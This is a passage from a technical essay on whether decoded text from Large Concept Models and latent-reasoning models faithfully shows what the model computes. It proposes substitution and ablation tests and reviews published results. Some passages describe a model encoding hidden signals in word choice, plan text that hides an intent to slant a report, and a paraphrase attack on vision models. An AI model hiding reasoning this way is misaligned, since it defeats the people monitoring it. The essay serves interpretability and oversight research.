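Drift concerns what happens over many steps. Premise 4 can be tested at a single step, by continuing from the same point in two ways:

1. Run the LCM until it predicts a vector v.
2. Leave v in the context and record the next predicted vector, F(v).
3. Go back, replace v with E(D(v)), the encoding of its decoded text, and record F(E(D(v))).
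4. Measure the distance between the two predictions.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the random numbers a diffusion model starts from, because otherwise two runs could differ even with identical contexts. Repeating the test with many sets of starting numbers would also show whether the substitution changes which continuations are likely, rather than just changing one continuation.

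When the remainder r = v − E(D(v)) is short, the result is roughly

F(v) − F(E(D(v))) ≈ J r

where J is a matrix that describes how the next prediction responds to small shifts in v. Suppose J multiplies shifts in one direction by 5 and shifts in all others by 0.1. A remainder of length 0.02 in the sensitive direction moves the next prediction by 0.1, while a remainder of length 0.10 in another direction moves it by only 0.01. The test therefore measures something that the round-trip displacement alone cannot.

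If the two predictions agree, the content missing from the text made no difference to that step. This supports premise 4 only if the model was using the vector. To check, the inspector can replace v with the encoding of an unrelated sentence. If the next prediction doesn't change, the model is ignoring that position, and the agreement is not evidence of how complete the text is.

Disagreement shows that the remainder affects the next step, but not what the remainder is. It could be content that the decoder failed to express, such as a second event blended into the vector, or it could be error that disrupts the model's prediction. For comparison, the inspector can add random shifts of the same length as r. If they change the next prediction just as much, there is no sign that the remainder is special. If they change it far less, the remainder points in directions to which the model is unusually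 sensitive. The inspector can then decode both continuations and check whether they differ consistently, for example whether v repeatedly leads to repairs that its decoded text never mentioned.

A change of wording can also matter, even if a reader would call it harmless. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) sampled vectors near the SONAR embedding of a question about an image, decoded them, and searched for paraphrases that made a vision model mark the wrong part of the image. The search succeeded on several models. But it looked for worst cases, and in the paper's comparison with human judgements, the best version of its automatic check on meaning was right about only 67% of the pairs it accepted as paraphrases. The result is still a reason to include ordinary paraphrases of D(v) in the substitution test, to see how much the model responds to wording alone.

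Final answers are easier to compare than predicted vectors, but matching answers are weaker evidence than matching vectors. A multiple-choice answer is one of only a few options, so two chains of reasoning can differ at every step and still end on the same letter. The model may also reach the answer without using the altered vector. The next predicted vector has 1,024 numbers, and comparing it can reveal differences that later steps might erase.

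Comparing only the next predicted vector can miss a delayed effect, because an LCM can use any earlier sentence in its context. One remedy is to append the same real sentences to both versions and compare the model's predictions at each later position. A difference that first appears ten sentences later must then come from the substituted vector, not from continuations that had already diverged.

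### Text against vectors in GPT-2

No one appears to have published this test for an LCM. The closest experiment is in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, where Hwang and colleagues ran their GPT-2 models with both discretized and continuous inference. Those models don't use SONAR.

In their semantic embeddings, the encoder reads a single reasoning step and the decoder learns to reproduce it. The decoder reproduced at least 98.5% of unseen steps exactly in all four test areas. In their contextual embeddings, the encoder reads the question and all the steps so far, and the decoder learns to write the next step. A contextual embedding therefore represents what should follow rather than what a given sentence states. The team trained a basic version and an aligned version, which adds the extra term that pulls each vector towards the semantic embedding of the right step. A mixed design took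 semantic embeddings as input and predicted contextual ones.

Semantic embeddings are the better guide to SONAR, since SONAR also encodes each sentence on its own. With contextual embeddings, re-encoding also uses the question and the earlier steps, so it can restore information that the decoded sentence lacks.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on logic puzzles (ProsQA), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and block-stacking plans (Blocksworld). Each cell lists the figure for discretized inference first, then the figure for continuous inference.

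| Embeddings | Logic | Everyday knowledge | Mathematics | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83.6 / 86.0 | 28.5 / 27.5 | 38.9 / 29.6 | 32.9 / 30.8 |
| Contextual, basic | 91.4 / 92.6 | 35.2 / 37.0 | 39.0 / 37.4 | 70.0 / 70.5 |
| Contextual, aligned | 79.8 / 81.6 | 40.3 / 35.5 | 37.1 / 38.3 | 76.3 / 80.8 |
| Mixed | 83.8 / 85.4 | 34.9 / 33.6 | 40.3 / 29.3 | 67.1 / 52.4 |

Hwang and colleagues call the gaps between the two modes narrow, at 3.3 points on everyday knowledge and 0.7 on mathematics, but those figures compare only the better contextual score in each mode. With semantic embeddings, passing through text raised the mathematics score by 9.3 points, or about 120 of the roughly 1,300 test problems. The mixed design gained even more from text in both mathematics and planning, but probably for a different reason. In continuous inference, it receives its own contextual predictions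 where it is meant to receive semantic embeddings.

Continuous inference did better on the logic puzzle with every kind of embedding, but only by 1.2 to 2.4 points (6 to 12 of 500 questions). In planning, it led by 4.5 points with the aligned embeddings (about 17 of 380 problems). The team reports the best test score among the saved versions of each model, so small differences like these are less reliable than the 9.3-point gap.

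Total scores also don't show how often the two modes differed on individual problems. With aligned embeddings, discretized and continuous inference scored 37.1% and 38.3% in mathematics. The share of problems that only one of them got right could be anything from 1.2%, if one set of correct answers contained the other, to 75.4%, if the sets did not overlap. On the logic puzzle with basic embeddings, the gap is also 1.2 points, but the scores are so high that this share can't exceed 16.0%. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the text and the vector lead to the same reasoning. Hwang and colleagues don't report paired answers for each problem or compare the next predicted vectors.

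Both semantic scores in planning are below the 36.8% that GPT-2 reached when it learned to answer with no intermediate steps. The decoded steps of a model that scores this low would be a poor guide to solving the problem, even if they matched its vectors exactly.

### Does text remove errors or content?

Hwang and colleagues then added random noise to the aligned model's vectors on mathematics and everyday-knowledge tasks. In discretized inference, they added it either to the predicted vector before decoding or to the re-encoded vector before it entered the model. In continuous inference, they added it to the predicted vector, which went directly into the next step. Accuracy fell faster on mathematics than on everyday knowledge, and discretized inference was more robust to the noise on both.

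Replacing the embedding with text probably helps by removing noise. If a noisy vector and a clean one both decode to "3 × 5 = 15", encoding that text gives the same vector in either case. In continuous inference, the noise stays in the context, where it can disturb every later prediction. If so, the text leaves out mostly error, and removing that error accounts for the 9.3-point gain in mathematics.

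The logic results suggest the opposite reading. Hwang and colleagues propose that keeping several possibilities open helps solve the puzzle. If so, decoding to a sentence that states only one would discard others the model was still using, and accuracy would drop slightly, as it did.

The noise experiment can't be used to tell which reading is right. Noise that researchers add is error by definition, so the experiment shows that text can filter out error, but not that the remainder of an ordinary prediction is error. Text may well both filter out error and lose content in the same model. The evidence favours error for mathematics with semantic embeddings. Lost content is a plausible explanation for the logic puzzle, but the case for it rests on small differences.

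Both interpretations count against premise 4, though, for someone reading the text of a model in continuous inference. Suppose the decoder writes "3 × 5 = 15", but the vector is slightly off and the model continues as if the product were 16. The reader sees a correct step followed by a wrong answer, and nothing in the text explains the error. Even if the extra 1 was a mistake and not a thought, the later steps used it and the text left it out.

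The mathematics result suggests how often this could matter. If the same trained model produced both semantic scores, switching from vectors to text changed whether the answer was right on at least 9.3% of the problems. The scores may have come from different saved versions of the model, and GPT-2 with its own embeddings differs greatly from a 7-billion-parameter LCM. But the LCM also has to continue from its own imperfect predictions, so it is exposed to the same basic problem.

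### Making the text the state that the model carries forward

Discretized inference at every step is one way to satisfy premise 4, because the remainder then cannot reach later steps. An inspector could also edit a sentence and see the model continue from the edit.

Discretized inference requires more computation than continuous inference. For ten steps of twenty tokens, the attention estimate rises from 100 units to about 4,100, and the encoder and decoder add work for every token. On the planning task, which has the longest chains, Hwang and colleagues measured 58.7 billion operations per problem for chain-of-thought, 28.6 billion for continuous inference with aligned embeddings and 52.3 billion for discretized inference. Using text therefore eliminated most of the saving over chain-of-thought.

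If people read an LCM's output, the decoder has to run anyway, so replacing the embedding with text adds only one encoder pass per sentence and the delay of finishing each sentence before predicting the next. *SONAR-LLM* estimates that a 600-million-parameter sentence model needs less compute than a token model of the same design for inputs longer than about 4,096 tokens, even counting SONAR's encoder and decoder. That estimate assumes sentences of 60 tokens. With Barrault and colleagues' figure of ten to twenty, the advantage would begin at longer inputs.

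The effect on accuracy depends on the model. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) tests ways of feeding back the output of a system that predicts one vector for every four tokens. On a measure of text prediction where higher is better, the system scored 4.70 with the decoded tokens, 3.25 with the vector and 4.40 with both. The decoder recovers the tokens almost perfectly, so converting the vector to text loses almost nothing, and the paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of unpacking such a compact vector. Adding the vector to the tokens didn't help, which suggests that it held little useful information beyond them. An LCM would gain less from feeding back text, because it would compress the decoded sentence into a SONAR vector again before reading it. This round trip would also introduce any errors SONAR makes in decoding and re-encoding, and for figures and identifiers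 those could outweigh the benefit.

Hwang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a model passes through text only at critical points. This would save computation, but an inspector reading the text could still miss information the model uses. If the tenth sentence goes through text while the first nine remain in the context as predicted vectors, the model can still draw on anything those vectors contain. To prevent this, the system would have to replace every earlier prediction with the encoding of its text at each critical point.

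Even with text at every step, the model could come to depend on features of the text that readers overlook. If training rewarded good answers, the model might learn to predict vectors that decode to "warned" in one situation and "cautioned" in another, and to use the choice of word as a signal. Having a second model paraphrase each sentence before encoding it would disrupt such a signal, but would introduce a little drift at every step.

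## Computation between one sentence embedding and the next

Feeding text back into an LCM at every step would make later sentences depend only on words a person can read, but it would not show how the model gets from one sentence to the next. The fifth premise of the argument for trusting decoded text is that the reasoning passes through the sentence vectors.

### What runs between two sentences

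To predict one sentence, the 7-billion-parameter LCM runs the preceding vectors through the contextualizer's 5 layers. It then runs a noisy vector through the denoiser's 14 layers, 40 times over. That makes 5 + 40 × 14 = 565 layers in sequence before the model outputs a single vector. (Guidance adds a second run of the denoiser at each step, without the context, but the two runs can happen side by side.)

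A token model does a similar amount of computation per sentence. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it runs 640 layers in sequence to generate a twenty-token sentence, but it outputs a readable token after every 32.

The LCM's layers work with vectors of 4,096 numbers, and training compares only the denoiser's final output with a SONAR embedding. SONAR's decoder takes 1,024 numbers, so it can't decode the layers' vectors without some conversion.

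As Barrault and colleagues describe it, the denoiser uses the contextualizer's output and the vector it is currently denoising, but not its own states from earlier sentences. Whatever the 560 denoiser layers compute for the seventh sentence can therefore reach the eighth only through the 1,024 numbers of the seventh vector. The contextualizer's states for earlier sentences remain available, but they are computed entirely from the sentence vectors, so they give the LCM no memory beyond those vectors, and an inspector with the model could recompute them.

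The model can still bypass most of its earlier sentences, because every prediction has access to the whole prompt. Suppose the prompt describes cracks in the only bridge to the hospital, and the model's fourth sentence is "Ambulances took the long way round." The model could derive this directly from the prompt without using its first three sentences. Such shortcuts are probably common in summarization, one of the LCM's main tests, because the article's vectors stay in the context. The facts in a summary's third sentence can therefore come from the article instead of the summary's first two sentences.

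### Decoding the denoising steps

The LCM estimates the clean vector at each of its 40 diffusion steps, whereas many diffusion models estimate the noise. An inspector could therefore decode all 40 estimates and get a reading every 14 layers instead of every 565.

As explained earlier, the early readings are likely to be blends of the sentences that could follow. How long a blend lasts depends on how far apart the candidates are. Take two equally likely sentences at distance D, and a noisy vector made from one of them with weight α on the sentence and σ on the noise. On average, the evidence for the right sentence is

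log-odds = α²D² ÷ 2σ²

This reaches 4.5, or odds of about 90 to 1, when α ÷ σ = 3 ÷ D. Suppose two unrelated events are 30 apart on the model's normalized scale, and two sentences that differ only in a figure are 3 apart. The events become distinguishable when α ÷ σ reaches 0.1, and the figures when it reaches 1. Under the LCM's default noise schedule, that happens after about 3 of the 40 steps for the events and after 20 for the figures.

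The distances are invented, and the calculation assumes an ideal network choosing between only two sentences. With thousands of candidates, the blends would last longer. But the estimates should still settle in the same general order, with the subject early and the details late.

The estimates might decode first to a vague sentence about a bridge, then to the council closing it, and finally to the council closing it on Monday. That order would come from the distances between sentences in SONAR space and from the noise schedule. It would not show that the model inferred the closure from the bridge's condition, or the day from the closure, though a reader could easily take it that way.

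The estimate is also only part of what the next step receives. In a standard version of the procedure that adds no fresh noise,

next noisy vector = α′ × estimate + σ′ × remaining noise

where α′ and σ′ are the weights at the next noise level, and the remaining noise is whatever the estimate does not account for in the current vector. Two runs can have nearly the same estimate and still end at different sentences because their remaining noise differs. In fact, the context and the starting noise then determine the final sentence before the first step, even though the first estimate decodes to a blend. A blended reading is therefore no proof that the model is still weighing options. (Barrault and colleagues' general description includes some added noise along the way, which would leave part of the choice open for longer.)

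Some features of the sentence come from the sampling procedure, so an inspector won't find a reason in the prompt for everything the model writes. Barrault and colleagues found that increasing the scale of the starting noise usually produced longer sentences, and that the output fitted its context best at scales between 0.5 and 0.7.

Guidance also produces two estimates of the next sentence embedding, one with the context and one without. Decoding both would show what the model would have written without the preceding sentences and how those sentences changed it. The quantized LCMs have intermediate points to decode too, since the sum of the first few codebook entries is already a rough SONAR vector.

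### Plan vectors

The planning variant adds a plan vector, which can be decoded into text, before each passage. To build its training data, Barrault and colleagues split documents into about 320 million paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a short topic description for each paragraph, and the team represented each description as a single concept, as it did each sentence. The model learned to predict a "break" vector at the end of a paragraph, then the plan vector, then the sentences of the next paragraph.

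The comparison model was a One-Tower LCM of the same size, trained on the same data for the same number of steps but without breaks or plans. The planning model's lead in coherence (2.82 against 2.74) was statistically significant but small, about an eighth of the standard deviation between stories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both wrote the topic descriptions and judged the texts, so its ratings may have favoured texts organized like its own. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

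SONAR's decoder should work reasonably well on plan vectors, because training pushes these vectors towards the encodings of real descriptions. A decoded plan might read "How the council responded to the damaged bridge." A reader would learn the intended subject before the passage began and could notice if the passage moved away from it.

The plan would not show why the model chose that subject or what claims it would make about it. A topic description also leaves out what the paragraph is meant to achieve. If the model were slanting a report to alarm its readers, the plan might still decode to a neutral phrase about the council's response.

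The higher coherence score also doesn't prove that the sentences follow the plan. The improvement could come from marking paragraph breaks, or from the extra prediction the model makes before each passage. To test this, one could keep the earlier sentences and replace the plan with the encoding of another topic. If the passage stayed on its original subject, the original plan would have described the passage without guiding it.

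### Decoding hidden layers

Hwang and colleagues looked further inside a sentence-level model with a tool called SentenceLens. It takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and passes it to the decoder that normally turns the model's finished predictions into sentences. They applied it to the earlier example about why a hungry person would go fishing, which comes from GPT-2 Large, a model with 36 layers, in continuous inference. In paraphrase, the readings were:

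| Prediction | Sentences decoded from earlier layers | Sentence decoded from the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eating a lot gives people energy (layer 19); hungry people act to satisfy their hunger (layer 22) | A hungry person is probably doing something that requires food |
| 2 | A hungry person is likely to eat (layer 9); catching fish is physical activity (layer 20) | People who enjoy the outdoors often fish |
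| 3 | People who enjoy catching fish often go fishing (layer 4); catching fish can be enjoyable (layer 21) | People fish for fun |
| 4 | Catching fish provides food (layers 9 and 21) | Fishing is a recreational activity |
| 5 | Fishing is a good reason to go fishing (layer 5) | The answer is "catching fish" |

The final-layer sentences do not support the answer the model gives. The hidden layers before the fourth sentence decode to "The act of catching fish provides a direct source of food," which is the missing step. If that reading is right, the most important step of the reasoning was present in the hidden layers but never became a sentence vector, which is how premise 5 can fail.

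There is reason to be cautious about text decoded from before the final layer. The decoder was trained to decode finished predictions, and it will produce a sentence from any vector. A decoder trained on everyday-knowledge questions might well mention food in a sentence about fish even if the vector contributed little. Five predictions through 36 layers also give 180 states, and the example shows nine readings from before the final layer, taken from different layers each time. Someone who picks layers after seeing the text can assemble a sensible story from mostly incoherent readings.

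Even an accurate reading would show only that the information was present, not that the model used it to produce the answer. If the model relies on that information, removing the component of the state that represents fish as food should make "catching fish" less likely.

The lower soundness ratings Hwang and colleagues got from GPT-4o don't settle whether the readout is accurate either. They measure how good the reasoning looks, so a low rating could mean that the readout is poor or that it accurately reports poor reasoning. Written reasoning also had flaws. On the fishing question, the model that wrote out its steps gave seeing the fish as a primary motivation, then answered "catching fish".

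Hwang and colleagues also observed that the correct answer often appears early in the decoded steps. When it does, the later sentences may contribute little to it.

An inspector could try something similar on an LCM by taking a state from the middle of the denoiser and applying the small final layer that normally converts the denoiser's output into a SONAR vector. The same cautions would apply, because training prepares only the states from the denoiser's last layer for that conversion.

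### Models that reason in hidden states without a sentence decoder

The latent reasoning models Coconut and CODI have no sentence decoder. Both feed the final layer's vector back as the next input, though CODI first passes it through a small network. In their GPT-2 Small versions, only 12 layers separate one vector from the next. Researchers usually read a vector by listing the vocabulary entries it most resembles, which gives scattered words and numbers instead of a sentence.

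Using vectors that decode into sentences doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, their basic contextual model scored higher than Coconut on planning (70.5% against 37.9%), mathematics (37.4% against 34.1%) and everyday knowledge (37.0% against 34.0%), but lower on the logic puzzle (92.6% against 97.0%).

Neither set of scores shows that the models used the vectors to reason. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this for Coconut and CODI by ending the latent reasoning early, after zero to five of the usual six vectors. They found that the models rarely needed any of the vectors on two logic tasks. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it before their answers stopped changing.

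They then trained models that could answer directly, with written steps or with latent vectors, so that all three modes shared the same training. On the logic tasks, direct answers were as accurate as latent reasoning for Coconut and within 0.4 points of it for CODI. Even on arithmetic, Coconut's direct and latent modes differed by less than a point. The advantage that earlier work had attributed to latent reasoning probably came from training on worked solutions.

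That result also affects how to interpret the sentence-level models' scores. On the logic puzzle, Hwang and colleagues' basic contextual model did far better than a GPT-2 trained only to give answers, which scored 76.7%. But only the sentence-level model had learned from the reasoning steps, so the gap doesn't show that it needed its predicted sentences when it answered.

The recovery rates of 65–93% on arithmetic, where Coconut and CODI did need their vectors, also depend on the method. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten vocabulary entries closest to each vector and counted numbers in the question as available. Without those numbers, the rate fell to 8–17% for every model except the GPT-2 version of Coconut, because the vectors mostly held intermediate results, not the numbers used to compute them. For example, a reader could see a 40 but would have to work out from the question that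 it came from 5 × 8.

Chance explains little of this, since calculations from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time. But the models also encoded a correct calculation in 24% to 36% of the problems they got wrong, though they encoded an incorrect one more strongly. Finding the right steps in a vector therefore doesn't guarantee that the model followed them.

For a stricter check, the researchers changed a number in the question and looked for the matching change in the decoded result. With the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they verified a complete calculation in 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and in 67% when it had to pass all three. This shows that the vectors track the question, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe state that it doesn't prove the model uses the decoded steps to reach its answer.

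### Training a decoder for each step

In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) made these models more like an LCM. They found that Coconut became unstable when given more vectors to reason with. At five reasoning steps, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. The vectors had become very similar to one another. They still held numbers but had largely lost operators such as + and −.

Their remedy adds a decoder during training. The decoder receives one vector, without the question, and must write the corresponding reasoning step. Its error passes back into the model, which encourages each vector to hold one distinct step. This raised the accuracy of Coconut on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8% and kept training stable when more vectors were used. After training, the model runs without the decoder, but a researcher can reattach it to display the steps.

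Like an LCM, the resulting model has one readable vector per step. Its decoder was trained on the model's own vectors, so it fits them better than SONAR's frozen decoder fits an LCM's predictions. But as with unfreezing SONAR's decoder, the model and decoder can develop their own conventions.

### An audit with controls

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, set out four properties that a reasoning vector needs if it is to stand in for written reasoning, and measured them in six methods. For CODI, with and without SIM-CoT's step decoder, the results were:

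| Property | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Replacing the written reasoning with the vectors leaves the model's next words unchanged | Passed |
| Minimality | The vectors keep what the answer needs and discard the rest of the question | Failed |
| Separability | Questions with different answers have distinguishable vectors | Passed |
| Stability | The vectors ignore differences of wording and reflect how varied the model's answers would be | Passed, but with no test of wording |

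Three methods that build vectors without any training failed all four. Causality is the property closest to premise 5. Its measure is

reasoning recovered = 1 − (error with the vectors ÷ error with no reasoning)

where the error is how far the model's word probabilities differ from those after written reasoning. Full recovery is 100%. Seddik and Fard compared each question's own vectors with vectors from another question and with random ones:

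| Model | Own vectors | Another question's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 89.0% | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| CODI with step decoder, Llama-3.2-1B | 92.2% | 45.8% | 74.1% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 83.8% | 55.5% | 16.3% |
| CODI with step decoder, GPT-2 | 76.5% | 38.6% | 10.1% |

CODI's own vectors recovered 89.0%, but random vectors recovered 64.2% on the same model, so much of the effect doesn't depend on what the vectors contain. The 89.0% therefore doesn't show that CODI's vectors held nearly all of the reasoning. Content does matter, though, since vectors from another question did worse than random ones, presumably by pushing the model toward wrong answers.

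Adding the step decoder did not make the models depend more on the vectors' contents. The lead over random vectors fell from 24.8 to 18.1 points on Llama and from 67.5 to 66.4 on GPT-2. Training a vector to decode into the right step makes it easier to read but does not ensure that the model relies on it more.

Seddik and Fard leave readability out of their definition because they regard it as a property of the observer, so a vector could pass their whole audit and mean nothing to a person. When they gave each model its own vectors in an ordinary prompt and asked for the answer, the vectors supplied only 4% to 33% of the information that the written answer would have. This hints that the models could use vectors whose content they could not readily put into words, although the unfamiliar prompt may explain some of the shortfall.

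CODI's vectors were better than embeddings of its answers at showing whether repeated attempts would give different answers. If an LCM's vectors also carry this kind of uncertainty, a single decoded sentence probably won't show it.

### What the sentence bottleneck adds, and how to test it

An LCM is easier to inspect than Coconut or CODI in one important respect. It produces vectors at regular intervals in a space that already had a decoder, and the denoiser can pass its results to later sentences only through these vectors. The vectors are therefore a good place to look for what the model carries forward, but they reveal little about how the model computed them, since 565 layers can separate one vector from the next.

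How much the computation between embeddings matters probably depends on the task. If a problem needs more steps than the model can complete within one prediction, some intermediate results have to pass through the sentence vectors. Otherwise, the model may produce the sentences before the conclusion only because documents usually contain them.

Diffusion makes it fairly easy to test whether the LCM uses a decision that appears in a decoded sentence. An inspector could give the LCM a prompt that leaves a council's decision open, then run it with different starting noise until one run produces a vector that decodes to "The council closed the bridge" and another produces one that decodes to "The council kept the bridge open." Both vectors are natural continuations of the same prompt. The inspector would then have the LCM predict the next sentence from each vector, using the same noise for both,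 and repeat this many times. If ambulances take the long way round after the closure vector and cross as usual after the other, the model is using the decision.

To look for shortcuts, the inspector could take two prompts that lead to different conclusions and swap only the vectors for the sentences between prompt and conclusion. Suppose the prompt about a cracked bridge is followed by the vector for "The council kept the bridge open." If the model predicts that ambulances will cross, its prediction is consistent with the intermediate sentence, while a predicted detour is consistent with the prompt. Contradictory contexts may confuse the model, so this test needs controls like Seddik and Fard's: random vectors of the same length, vectors from other documents and harmless paraphrases.

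Removing sentences would be the equivalent of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early stopping. The inspector would delete the intermediate vectors one at a time, add the encoding of a fixed sentence such as "This was the final outcome," and compare the predicted conclusions. If the conclusion stays the same with all the intermediate vectors deleted, the model didn't need them to reach it.

Similar changes could show when the model chooses a sentence within a single prediction. At a given denoising step, the inspector would replace the estimate with the encoding of another sentence, keep the remaining noise and let the process finish. If a replacement at step 5 determines the result but the original sentence returns after a replacement at step 30, the model settled on the original sentence between those steps. Swapping the contextualizer's outputs between two runs would show which earlier positions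 supplied the information, because the denoiser receives the context only through those outputs.

If deleting a sentence doesn't change the output, the model may still use that sentence when it is present, because it could have recomputed the deleted content from the prompt. The tests would also have to cover each kind of task separately. Coconut relied on its vectors for arithmetic but hardly at all for logic, so an LCM's sentences might guide a long story yet have no effect on a news summary.
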